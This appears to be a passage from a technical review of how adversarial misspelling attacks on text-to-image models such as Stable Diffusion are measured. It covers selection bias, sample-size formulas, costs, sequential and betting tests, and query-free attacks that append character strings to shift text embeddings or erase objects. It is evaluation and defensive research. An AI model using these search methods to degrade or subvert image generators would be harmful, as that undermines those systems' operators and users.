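The attacks needed few changes. Look-alike edits took the fewest, with an average edit distance of 1.8 to 2.4 when the t-test guided the search and 1.2 to 1.4 when MMD did. Attacks with MMD made fewer edits and did less damage in every row of the table. Because the two methods had different stopping thresholds, this doesn't show that MMD guides the search less effectively, and Gao and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

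Two statements in the paper do not match these results. The paper reports a success rate of at least 75% in human evaluation, which is true for the t-test but not for MMD, where the rates on DiffusionDB were 70% to 74%. It also describes the ChatGPT and LAION-COCO prompts as the most susceptible, perhaps because they are clearly written. But annotators judged attacks on the SBU captions successful more often than attacks on LAION-COCO in all six comparisons.

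Ranking the prompt sets by their fall in CLIP score gives yet another order. With the t-test, scores fell most for DiffusionDB prompts, by 6.3 to 6.5 points, yet these prompts had the lowest success rate among annotators. ChatGPT prompts had one of the highest success rates, although their scores fell least, by 4.4 to 4.9 points. The success rate for DiffusionDB may be low because annotators already gave many of its pictures a low rating, which would leave less room for a fall of more than one point.

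The success rates also lack a control, in which annotators would rate two sets of images from the same unaltered prompt. If the second set scored more than a point lower for 10% of prompts, part of an 80% success rate would be due to chance.

### Whether the attack misleads the encoder or the denoiser

Gao and colleagues used the slopes discussed earlier, which relate lost image match to lost text similarity, to separate harm done by the text encoder from harm done in the denoising. Their paper includes a contradictory sentence about which slope is steeper. It also gives the largest gap between the two attacks as 0.15, although the slopes in its example, 0.21 and 0.46, differ by 0.25. The slopes are therefore weak evidence about how much harm each attack does.

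The experiment would be hard to interpret even if its numbers were consistent. The attack on the denoising process selected edits that kept the text similarity high and the image match low, and these same two quantities determine the slope. Selecting edits this way should produce a steep slope, and chance variation in the images would make it steeper.

### How a search turns luck into damage

Suppose that all five candidates for a word are harmless and the evaluator scores 15 images from each. If scores have a standard deviation of σ, an average of 15 scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of

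σ/√15 ≈ 0.26σ

The lowest of five such averages is typically 1.16 of these standard deviations below the true mean. The search keeps that candidate, which therefore appears to lower the score by

1.16 × 0.26σ ≈ 0.30σ

If σ is two CLIP points, a harmless misspelling appears to lower the score by 0.6 points. This is selection bias, the error that comes from using the same data both to choose a winner and to measure how good it is. The bias grows with the number of candidates. The worst of ten harmless misspellings would appear to lower the score by 0.40σ, and the worst of fifty by 0.58σ. An attack that tries more candidates can therefore look stronger than its rival without doing more damage.

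Selection bias also makes p-values too small. Suppose the evaluator compares each candidate with the same 15 reference images, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The worst of five harmless candidates will give a significant result about 17% of the time, and the worst of ten about 25% of the time. Stopping at the first candidate to pass a threshold has the same effect, because each new candidate adds another chance of a false positive.

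With a yes-or-no outcome and one image per candidate, the bias is easier to calculate. If the ball is missing from an image with probability p, then the probability that at least one of K images lacks a ball is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The correctly spelt prompt in the earlier example left out the red ball in one picture out of 20, so p is 0.05. If misspelling the prompt changes nothing, the chance of getting at least one picture without the ball is still 23% in five tries, 40% in ten and 92% in fifty. An evaluator who reports only the prompt and its failed picture will seem to have found an attack.

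The bias can be very large. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that a prompt search on a text-to-video model had an apparent success rate of 46.7% on the seed used to choose the prompts and 7.5% on unused seeds. However, the lower figure comes from a later version of the search and a larger set of prompts.

Gao and colleagues report average score drops that are too large to come from luck alone. They do not mention generating new images for the final measurement, so the scores may include selection bias. But if σ is two points, the worst of ten harmless edits would appear to lower the score by about 0.8 points, and the t-test attacks lowered it by 4.4 to 6.5. Luck matters more for the weakest attack in the table, in which sound-alike edits chosen with MMD lowered the score on ChatGPT prompts by only 1.5 points. Even there, the bias is probably less than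 0.8 points, because the search chose edits by their MMD and not by their score.

The bias is greatest when the candidates are about equally harmful. If one is far more harmful than the others, the search will pick it whatever the seeds, and its measured damage will be close to its true damage.

### Measuring again with new seeds

The remedy is to test the chosen prompt only on new images, generated with seeds that the search did not use. Because these images did not influence the choice of prompt, a harmless misspelling is as likely to score above the original prompt as below it, and a test at the 5% level again has a 5% false-positive rate.

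The final test should also use new reference images. If the old ones happened to score unusually high, every candidate looked more harmful than it was, and the search was more likely to pass its threshold. Reusing them would bias the final test in the same way.

Generating new images for both prompts adds two batches to a search that already took about 15 to 21, or roughly a tenth more images if the batches are the same size. An alternative that needs no new images is to correct the threshold for the number of candidates, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05 after ten candidates. This limits false positives, but it makes real damage harder to detect and leaves the estimate of the damage too high.

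Another partial remedy is to use the same seeds for every candidate during the search. Some seeds give better images than others whatever the prompt. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* identified 65 "golden" seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 67 for SDXL Turbo, and these still gave better images than random seeds on a different set of 10,000 prompts. Sharing seeds prevents a candidate from looking harmful just because it got poor ones. But the search can still choose a misspelling that does badly only on those seeds, so the final measurement needs new ones.

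To build *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a benchmark of social stereotypes, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that lead an image generator to a stereotype without asking for it. They started with 4,705 candidates, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", which leaves the person's race open. For each one, they generated three images from the neutral prompt, three from a version that named the stereotyped group and three from a version that named the other group. They kept a candidate if either of two judging models rated the neutral images as closer, on average, to the stereotyped version. This left 1,831 prompts.

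They then generated images from 300 of the kept prompts and 300 of the rejected ones with three new seeds. Of the kept prompts, 61.2% still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones, so the selection had found a real difference. Some kept prompts did not show the lean again partly because of luck with the original seeds, and probably also because a prompt could qualify when only one of the judging models detected a lean.

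To measure the effect of chance directly, an evaluator can also run the search on edits that do nothing. The simplest way is to use the original prompt for all five candidates, give each its own seeds, and record how harmful the "worst" one appears. Some of Gao and colleagues' typing errors are already edits of this kind, such as changes of case, which Stable Diffusion 1.x ignores. If the search picks the seven typing operations equally often, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the five candidates for a word leaves the model's input unchanged. If such a candidate is selected, the measured damage is due entirely to chance.

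If a misspelling fails the final test and the evaluator searches for another, the second one needs a fresh set of seeds, because reusing the first set would make it part of the search. The evaluator should also calculate the success rate over every prompt attacked, including those where the final test found no damage.

Testing the chosen prompt on a different model also produces new images, and it shows whether the prompt works beyond the original model. *RT2I-Bench* (Glentis et al., 2026) contains 1,439 prompts that lead to mismatched or attacker-chosen images across a wide range of systems. It also reports that the most effective attacks succeed more than 60% of the time on most of the models tested. Success across models is evidence that an attack didn't just benefit from a lucky seed, provided that nobody selected the prompts for succeeding on the same images. Failure to transfer is less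 informative, because a misspelling can consistently harm one model's output without affecting another's.

### Choosing an independent scorer

Testing a prompt on new seeds does not correct a scorer's systematic mistakes. Suppose a misspelling gives every picture a grainy texture that people hardly notice but that lowers the CLIP score. The search will favour that misspelling, and the score will be just as low on new seeds. To find the mistake, the evaluator needs a different scorer that does not make the same mistake.

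Applying a different scorer to the old images has the opposite weakness. Dai and colleagues also checked their selection with CLIP, which they had not used to make it, and found that the kept prompts leaned further towards the stereotype than the candidates as a whole. But they reused the images from the selection, so an unlucky set of seeds could have skewed both CLIP's scores and the judging models' scores. The final measurement of an attack needs both new seeds and a new scorer.

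Gao and colleagues used two versions of CLIP "to avoid over-fitting". Their search used ViT-L/14, which takes images 224 pixels wide, and their evaluation used ViT-L/14-336, which takes images 336 pixels wide. The two models are closely related. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), OpenAI made the 336-pixel version by training ViT-L/14 for one more epoch, or pass through the training data, on larger images.

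An experiment in *un²CLIP* (2025) shows that the extra training changed little. It paired the image encoder of one version with the text encoder of the other and used the mixed pairs to classify images. On all seven tests, each mixed pair's accuracy matched that of one of the intact versions to within 0.2 percentage points. The mixed pairs would have failed if the two versions had learned different embeddings.

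The 336-pixel version therefore gives little protection against mistakes that both versions share. Because it works with larger images, it may correct some errors that depend on fine detail, but a style or texture that misleads one version will probably mislead the other. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses the text encoder from ViT-L/14, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues note, so if the experiments used a 1.x model, the generator, the search and the evaluation all relied on nearly the same network.

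The annotators' ratings are much better evidence than CLIP scores because the annotators do not share CLIP's weaknesses. The ratings confirm that most of the attacks made the images visibly worse and did not just lower their CLIP scores. But if the annotators saw the images that the search had selected, their ratings do not correct for random seeds that happened to produce bad images.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues search without generating images, so the random seed cannot influence which edit they choose. Their attack looks for the edit that moves the prompt's text embedding furthest from the original, within a limit on the number of changed characters. They then generate images and score them with ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model. Because the edit is chosen beforehand, the first images they generate are a fair test of it. However, the search cannot find misspellings that spoil the images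 but barely move the text embedding. The scorer is also still a CLIP model, so a question-answering scorer or a panel of people would be a more independent check.

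## Working out how many images are needed and what they cost

The final test of a misspelling needs enough new images to detect the smallest drop in score that the evaluator cares about. A formula gives this number, which is small for a large drop and grows very quickly as the drop gets smaller.

### Deriving the number of images

Suppose the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of σ, the misspelling lowers the average score by d standard deviations, and the evaluator generates n images from each prompt. The average of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The statistic z is the observed difference divided by the square root of that variance.

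As before, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when z exceeds 1.645. If the misspelling does harm, z varies around d√(n/2) with a standard deviation of 1. To detect the harm 70% of the time, this centre must lie 0.524 above the threshold, because a normal variable has a 70% chance of exceeding a value 0.524 standard deviations below its centre. With z_α for 1.645 and z_β for 0.524, the requirement is

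d√(n/2) = z_α + z_β

and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d²

For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. The table shows the results and also gives each drop in CLIP points, assuming the scores have a standard deviation of two points.

| Drop, in standard deviations | Drop, in CLIP points | Images per prompt, 70% power | Images per prompt, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 235 | 309 |
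| 0.1 | 0.2 | 941 | 1,237 |

To detect a drop half as large, the evaluator has to halve the chance variation. That takes four times as many images because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of n.

The first row matches the plan Zhang and colleagues used. Their software gives 4.7057 for (z_α + z_β)², which leads to 37.6 images per prompt. The evaluator must also estimate σ from the same images, which raises the number to about 38.3. Their maximum of 59 is higher because their test may stop early.

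According to the formula, a test with 15 images from each prompt, the number that Gao and colleagues typically used for their scores, would detect a drop of half a standard deviation only 39% of the time. It would reach 70% power for a drop of about 0.8 standard deviations. Fifteen images are plenty for their strongest attacks, and larger samples are needed mainly when an attack's effect is small enough to be in doubt. If σ is two points, an attack that lowers the score by 4.4 points needs only two images per prompt by the formula, though in practice it needs a few more because two scores give a poor estimate of the spread.

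### Adjusting the formula

If the evaluator has set a minimum difference Δ, d must measure how far the true drop exceeds Δ, in standard deviations. If σ is two points and Δ is one point, a misspelling that lowers the score by two points gives d = 0.5 and requires 38 images from each prompt. A misspelling that lowers the score by 1.4 points gives d = 0.2 and requires 235 images from each prompt.

With the earlier figure of about 2,200 images, a drop of 0.05 standard deviations only brings the average z up to the threshold, so the test would still miss half of all such drops. Detecting 70% of them (a power of 0.7) takes about 3,800 images from each prompt.

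A stricter threshold also requires more images. An evaluator who has tried ten candidates can require a p-value below 0.005 instead of testing the winner on new seeds, but then needs 77 images per prompt to detect a drop of half a standard deviation with 70% power.

For missing objects, the variance depends on the failure rates p and p′, and the formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

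In the earlier example, the ball was missing from 5% of the pictures for the correct spelling and 20% of those for the misspelling. If those were the true rates, the evaluator would need about 44 pictures from each prompt for 70% power, more than twice the 20 in the example. The approximation is rough when failures are this rare.

### Why one image takes so long

An image classifier runs its network once per image, while a diffusion model runs its denoising network at every step. Many diffusion models run it twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, to strengthen the prompt's influence. The image models in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of AI energy use, took 20 to 50 steps, so one image can require up to 100 runs of the network.

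Larger images make each pass slower. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that FLUX divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and adds 512 text tokens. An image of 512 by 512 pixels therefore becomes 1,536 patches and tokens, and one of 1,024 by 1,024 becomes 4,608. This triples most of the work in a pass, while the work of comparing every patch and token with every other grows ninefold.

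*Where Do the Joules Go?* found that energy use varied twentyfold between image models at their default settings, and that the number of parameters was not the best predictor. *AI Image Generators*, a German news report by heise, covers tests of Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen in which energy use ranged from 0.051 watt-hours for a 512-pixel image to 3.58 watt-hours for a 1,024-pixel one, depending on the hardware and settings.

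*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that diffusion models generally use about as much energy per request as large language models such as Mistral Large (123 billion parameters). One reason is that a live service cannot generate many images at once without making its users wait. An evaluator has no users waiting, so it can run larger batches, up to the limit of the GPU's memory.

Speeds differ just as much. Heavily optimised versions of two recent open models, Flux.2 [dev] and Qwen-Image, take just under a second per image on Nvidia's B200 chips. In *GenAI Benchmarks*, a comparison of image models by IMG.LY, which sells image-editing software, one entry took 2.1 seconds and cost $0.002 per image, while another took 110.1 seconds and cost $0.155. The faster one produced smaller images and got a lower quality rating.

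### The bill for one prompt

Testing 400 random misspellings of one prompt, the number Zhang and colleagues used in one experiment, takes 15,200 images at 38 images per misspelling. The table shows the cost of this test and two more sensitive ones at IMG.LY's two rates, with 70% power and one image at a time.

| Drop to detect | Images | At 2.1 seconds and $0.002 | At 110.1 seconds and $0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
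| 0.5 | 15,200 | 9 hours, $30 | 19 days, $2,356 |
| 0.2 | 94,000 | 55 hours, $188 | 120 days, $14,570 |
| 0.1 | 376,400 | 9 days, $753 | 480 days, $58,342 |

Sending requests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the price. Electricity is a minor expense. Based on the energy figures heise reports, generating 15,200 images takes between 0.8 and 54 kilowatt-hours, which would cost at most about $11 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

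One prompt is not enough to judge a model, so these figures have to be multiplied by the number of prompts. The cheapest test in the table would take 547,200 images for 36 prompts, the number used in one of Zhang and colleagues' tables, and would cost about $1,100 at the lower price and $85,000 at the higher. Zhang and colleagues ran open models on their own RTX 3090 graphics cards and left out commercial ones such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney because their method sends so many queries. As a result, the most careful evaluations tend to cover models that anyone can download, and the services most people use get less scrutiny.

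Gao and colleagues report their computing time in GPU-days (one graphics processor running for one day). On Nvidia A100s, each combination of edit type, objective and prompt collection took about four GPU-days in the experiments that compared objectives and about three in the main experiment. All their experiments together took about 250 GPU-days.

The main comparisons account for 168 of those days, with 24 combinations taking four days each and 24 taking three. The random baseline and the attacks on separate parts of the model probably make up most of the rest. In the main experiment, three days for 100 prompts is about 43 minutes per prompt. If every query produced 15 images, each image took roughly ten seconds, including scoring and other overheads.

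### Reusing the reference images

The figure of 15,200 assumes that the evaluator generates 38 reference images once and reuses them for all 400 misspellings. Including those reference images, the total is 15,238. Generating new ones for each misspelling would bring the total to 30,400, about twice as many.

A larger reference set saves even more. With n images from a misspelt prompt and m reference images, the variance of the difference is

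σ²(1/n + 1/m)

With 38 images per misspelling and 38 reference images, the term in brackets is 0.0526. With 20 images per misspelling and 400 reference images it is 0.0525, so the test is just as sensitive. The total falls to 8,400 images, because the evaluator generates the extra reference images only once and saves 18 images on every misspelling. If misspellings widen the spread of scores, each will need somewhat more than 20 images. Chance variation in the shared reference set also affects all 400 verdicts, which matters when the evaluator combines them into a robustness rate.

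### Using the same seeds for both prompts

If a seed that gives a poor picture for the correct spelling also tends to give a poor one for the misspelling, the evaluator can cancel out much of that variation. The method is to generate both pictures from the same seed, subtract one score from the other, and test whether the average difference is above zero. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, the variance of the average difference is

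2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

and the number of images needed per prompt shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 19 pairs do the work of 38 images from each prompt. With 0.8, about eight pairs would be enough, plus one or two because so few differences give a poor estimate of their own spread.

The saving disappears if the evaluator uses the same seeds but runs an ordinary two-sample test. That test assumes independent scores, so it overestimates the chance variation. With 19 pairs and a correlation of 0.5, its false positive rate would be 1% instead of 5%, but it would detect a drop of half a standard deviation 44% of the time instead of 70%.

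The correlation ρ has to be measured for each model, and a trial run of 20 pairs gives a rough estimate. Mächtle and colleagues found that pictures with the same seed stay closer together, which suggests that ρ is usually positive, but they measured distances between images, not correlations between scores. ρ is likely to be lower for damaging misspellings, since a picture that no longer shows a ball has less in common with the original. Pairing needs fewer images than a reference set of 400 only if ρ is above about 0.5. It also requires setting the seed, which some commercial services do not allow.

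### Testing a faster model instead

Distillation trains a new model to produce in one or a few steps what an existing model produces in dozens. SDXL-Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL. Replacing 30 steps with one cuts the denoising work by a factor of about 30, but encoding the text and producing the final pixels take as long as before.

The result applies only to the distilled model, which was trained to imitate the original on the training prompts and may respond differently to "rde" or "skky". Zhang and colleagues tested SDXL-Turbo but not SDXL, so their results cannot show whether the two are equally robust.

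The spread of scores can also differ between the two models. If the distilled model's scores have a standard deviation of one point instead of two, a one-point drop is a full standard deviation, and detecting it can take ten images per prompt instead of 38. An evaluator comparing the models should therefore set the minimum difference in CLIP points, not standard deviations.

A distilled model is more useful for the search. The evaluator can look for damaging misspellings with the fast model and then test the most promising ones on the full model. This will miss any misspelling that harms only the full model.

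### Searching without generating images

The search that needs the least compute uses only the text encoder, which runs in a small fraction of the time it takes to generate an image. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduced this approach as an alternative to earlier work that needed 10,000 queries to the image generator for a single attack. Xia and colleagues' comparison lists this query-free attack as QF-Attack.

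The attack adds a five-character string to the end of the prompt and chooses the characters that minimise the cosine similarity between the original and altered text embeddings. Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of searching: a greedy search, a method that follows the encoder's gradients (PGD), and a genetic algorithm that kept 20 candidates and mutated them over 50 generations. They then generated ten images for each of 20 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are the average CLIP scores, multiplied by 100 to match the scale used so far:

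| Added characters | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7 |
| Random | 27.1 |
| Greedy search | 25.5 |
| PGD | 22.6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.3 |

The genetic algorithm lowered the score by 7.4 points, compared with 0.6 for random characters. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. However, nobody types such strings by accident, so the result is more relevant to deliberate attacks than to everyday mistakes.

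A second version of the attack removes one chosen object. To erase "a young man" from a prompt, the team had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending in "and a young man", embedded each with and without that phrase, and kept only the embedding components that shifted in the same direction every time. The search then changed those components as much as possible. The match between the images and the targeted object fell from 22.9 to 18.6, while random characters lowered it only to 22.3.

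The text of a prompt can easily suggest the wrong explanation for its effect. In one of their examples, adding a string beginning with "E" to "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced pictures of robots. The team suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into the name of the film *WALL-E*. But the full string lowered the score from 29.3 to 21.7, while adding only "E" gave 29.7 and adding "WALLE" gave 29.1. They used the same ten seeds for every version, which would have allowed a paired test, but they report only averages.

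### What the robust encoders did to the images

In June 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the same kind of search to test encoders they had retrained on misspelt versions of 80,000 captions. To misspell a caption, their software tried a space at each of 50 random positions, kept the position that moved the embedding furthest, and then put the most damaging of 50 random characters there.

Text-only search was also fast in their experiments. The stronger search that they used for evaluation took about 118 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences on a small CLIP model, or 0.9 seconds per sentence. Generating one image takes about as long on the fastest hardware.

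The next table gives the average CLIP scores of images generated from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The team attacked each encoder separately, so they tested each robust encoder on the edits that moved that encoder's embeddings most.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, robust encoder | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, robust encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
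| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Retraining helped most when the attack changed at least two characters. It slightly lowered the scores for correctly spelt captions, by half a point in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a tenth of a point in SDXL.

### Confirming the damage with images

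The same experiments show why an evaluator cannot judge an attack by its effect on the text embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, after one character was changed, the similarity between the original and altered embeddings was 56 for the original encoder and 87 for the robust one, where 100 means identical. Retraining therefore reduced the embedding's movement by about 70%, but it reduced the drop in image score by only about a quarter, from 4.0 points to 3.0.

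Comparing encoders by text similarity can even rank them in the wrong order. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to avoid unsafe content. On captions from Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, a one-character attack left SafeCLIP's text similarity at 77 and the original encoder's at 63, which makes SafeCLIP look more robust. But SafeCLIP's image score fell by 2.8 points and the original's by 2.6. That 0.2-point difference is small, though unlikely to be chance with 5,000 captions. Each encoder has its own embedding space, so the same distance can correspond to different amounts of damage.

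Generating images can also reveal harm that the search was not designed to find. When the attack changed four characters, the share of MS-COCO images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original encoder that triggered the model's filter for sexual or otherwise unsafe content rose from 0.64% to 2.70%. Comparing text embeddings would not have shown this increase.

An evaluator can still use far fewer images by searching with the text encoder and generating images only for the final test. Attacking 100 prompts this way and testing them with 38 images per version of each prompt takes 7,600 images. Again assuming 15 images per query, Gao and colleagues' search with the t-test would take about 27,000 images for 100 prompts before any final test. The text-only search, however, needs access to the text encoder or a close copy, which the makers of commercial image generators rarely provide.

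## Stopping image generation early

If a misspelling ruins every picture, the evaluator can see this long before generating 38 images from each prompt. Many harmless misspellings also look harmless early on. The evaluator could therefore generate fewer images by testing after every batch and stopping once the answer is clear. But the ordinary tests described so far require the evaluator to fix the number of images in advance, and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 gives too many false positives.

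### Why repeated testing inflates false positives

Suppose a misspelling has no effect, and the evaluator generates images in five equal batches, testing all the scores so far at the 5% level after each batch. The first test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The second includes new images, so it can be significant when the first was not, and the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 8%. That chance is about 13% after five tests and 17% after ten. Five tests on separate sets of images would give 23%, but each test here reuses all the earlier images, so the results tend to agree.

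If the test is repeated as images accumulate, the false positive rate can approach 100%, because the z statistic of a harmless misspelling keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Xu and colleagues describe the same mistake in a drug trial. The experimenters test 100 participants, find nothing, and test again a month later with 200. The second test is invalid even if all the data are independent, because the experimenters ran it only after the first found nothing.

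### Spending the error across planned looks

A group sequential design solves this by fixing a few looks in advance and setting a stricter threshold for each. It comes from clinical trials, and Zhang and colleagues planned theirs with rpact, a software package made for such trials. ProTIP, their method, allows five equally spaced looks and a total false-positive rate of 5%. The evaluator spends part of that 5% at each look. After a share s of the maximum number of images, the amount spent is

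α(s) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)s)

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Statisticians call this a Pocock-type spending function. It allows 1.48% at the first look, then a further 1.14%, 0.93%, 0.78% and 0.68%. The software sets each threshold so that a harmless misspelling has exactly that chance of crossing it for the first time at that look.

These thresholds form the efficacy boundary, above which the evaluator stops and calls the misspelling adversarial. Below a second, lower boundary, called the futility boundary, a significant result has become unlikely, so the evaluator stops and calls the misspelling harmless. ProTIP accepts a 30% chance of missing a drop of half a standard deviation, and divides that 30% across the looks in the same way. The last two columns of the table convert the boundaries into drops in CLIP score, assuming a standard deviation of two points.

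| Look | Images per prompt | Adversarial if z is above | Harmless if z is below | Adversarial if the drop is above | Harmless if the drop is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.176 | −0.145 | 1.92 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.144 | 0.511 | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 35 | 2.113 | 1.027 | 1.02 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 47 | 2.090 | 1.497 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 59 | 2.071 | 2.071 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The futility boundary is non-binding, which means that an evaluator can ignore it and keep generating images without raising the false-positive rate above 5%.

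The paper's appendix gives the correct thresholds for reproducing the method. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues compare the p-value with the cumulative error allowed so far, which is 2.62% at the second look. The correct level for that look is 1.60%. Using the cumulative figures would allow a 5% error at the last look alone, on top of the false positives from the first four.

### One misspelling, look by look

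This example uses invented scores with a standard deviation of two points. After 12 images from each prompt, the misspelt prompt "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky" scores 0.9 points lower on average than the correctly spelt one. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations, which gives a z of 0.45 × √(12/2), or 1.10. This lies between the two boundaries, so the evaluator generates another batch.

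After 24 images from each prompt, the average drop is 1.0 point and z is 1.73. An evaluator who tested every batch at the 5% level would stop, because 1.73 exceeds 1.645. ProTIP requires 2.144, so an evaluator using it continues. After 35 images from each prompt, the drop is 1.1 points and z is 2.30, which is above the new threshold of 2.113. The evaluator stops and calls the misspelling adversarial, having generated 70 images in total instead of the maximum of 118.

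If the misspelt prompt had scored 0.3 points higher at the first look, z would have been −0.37, and the evaluator would have called the misspelling harmless after 24 images in total. When a misspelling has no effect, the test has a 44% chance of stopping this way at the first look. When a misspelling truly lowers the score by half a standard deviation, that chance is 9%, and the chance of the test calling it harmless at one of the first four looks is 26%. The test misses 30% of such misspellings overall, most of them at these early looks.

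Early stopping also exaggerates the damage. To count as adversarial at the first look, a misspelling must appear to lower the score by at least 0.96 standard deviations, nearly twice the drop the design aims to detect. A misspelling that truly lowers the score by half a standard deviation can therefore count as adversarial at that look only if its measured effect is about twice its true effect. The evaluator should measure the drop again on new images, as after a search.

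### How early ProTIP's tests stopped

Zhang and colleagues report detailed results for 400 random perturbations of one prompt, with 10% of the words altered, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test classified 347 of them as harmless, 246 of these at the first look. It reached 97% of its harmless verdicts and 68% of its adversarial ones before the last look.

Two of these figures do not fit the design. At the first look, 246 of the 400 perturbations stopped as harmless, but only about 177 should have, even if none had any effect. Only 68% of adversarial verdicts came before the last look, when well over 80% should have, whatever the size of the true drop.

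Both discrepancies could come from shared reference images. The design's probabilities assume new images from both prompts for every comparison. If all 400 comparisons used the same references and the first 12 happened to score low, many perturbations would look harmless at once. If later references scored higher, more adversarial verdicts would come late. An evaluator can reduce this risk by generating a large reference set first and comparing every batch with all of it. The boundaries then have to be set from the precision at each look, which depends on the size of both sets.

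The prompt was also unusually favourable. Over 36 random prompts, with the same model and the same share of altered words, the number of harmless verdicts at the first look averaged 121, with a standard deviation of 70. The next table gives the averages for three models. Its last column assumes 400 perturbations per prompt, as before.

| Model | Adversarial, look 1 | Harmless, look 1 | Adversarial, looks 2–4 | Harmless, looks 2–4 | Left for look 5 |
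|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 47 | 121 | 56 | 145 | 31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48 | 100 | 60 | 154 | 38 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 64 | 136 | 48 | 126 | 26 |

On all three models, more than 90% of the verdicts came before the last look. Most early stops were for futility, so the lower boundary saves more images than the upper one.

### How many images early stopping saves

A verdict at the first look takes a fifth of the images needed at the last, a saving of four fifths that Zhang and colleagues describe less exactly as "saving 4 times the cost". This saving is relative to the sequential design's own maximum of 59 images per prompt, but a single test with the same error rates needs only about 38. The sequential maximum is higher because repeated looks require stricter thresholds and stopping for futility misses some real damage.

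The paper's appendix contains the fairer comparison, with a fixed-size test that has the same power. When there is no effect, the sequential test needs 41% fewer images on average. With a drop of half a standard deviation, it needs 21% fewer on average, but about one test in ten goes to the last look and uses 54% more images than the fixed-size test.

Real perturbations are a mixture of harmless and harmful ones. The averages over 36 prompts make it possible to estimate the saving for that mixture:

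| Model | Average images per altered prompt | Saving against 59 | Saving against 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25 | 57% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27 | 55% | 30% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 23 | 61% | 39% |

Early stopping is therefore worthwhile, but it saves about a third of the images, not four fifths. For 400 misspellings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduces the total from 15,200 images to about 10,100, not counting the references. Using the large reference set described earlier reduces the total to 8,400 without early stopping, and an evaluator can combine the two methods.

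### Tests that allow a look after every image

A group sequential design lets the evaluator check the results only at planned points, while an anytime-valid test keeps the false-positive rate at 5% no matter how often they check or when they stop.

Statisticians explain these tests through betting. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before generating each new pair of images, one from each prompt, they stake part of that wealth on a prediction, such as that the image from the original prompt will score higher. The wealth then changes by the rule

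W_new = W_old × (1 + λν)

where λ is the share staked and ν is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. If the misspelling has no effect, both outcomes are equally likely, so no way of choosing λ beforehand can make the wealth grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can look after every pair and call the misspelling adversarial once the wealth reaches 20.

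Suppose the misspelling lowers the score by half a standard deviation, so the original prompt wins about 64% of pairs, and the evaluator always stakes 28% of the current wealth. After three right predictions and one wrong one, the wealth is 1.28 × 1.28 × 1.28 × 0.72, or 1.51. At the typical growth rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 78 pairs. Bets that also use the size of the difference can reduce this to about 48, but only if the evaluator already knows the drop and the spread of the scores. A fixed-size test with 38 pairs detects this drop 70% of the time, whereas the betting test will almost certainly detect it if the evaluator keeps testing more pairs.

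When a misspelling is harmless, the evaluator's wealth tends to shrink, but the basic betting test has no lower boundary at which to stop. The evaluator can give up at any point without raising the false-positive rate, but cannot control how much real damage goes undetected as a result. Most of ProTIP's early verdicts were for futility, so a betting test would need its own futility rule to save as many images on random perturbations.

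### A tolerance for small changes

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used betting to check whether further training had changed a language model's behaviour. Their software gives both versions of the model the same prompts and scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier answers, places the bets. If b and b′ are the scores of the two new answers, the wealth changes by

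W_new = W_old × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The tolerance ε reduces the payoff of every bet. If no permitted network can detect an average difference above ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The wealth is therefore not expected to grow unless the change is larger than ε, so ε serves the same purpose as Δ.

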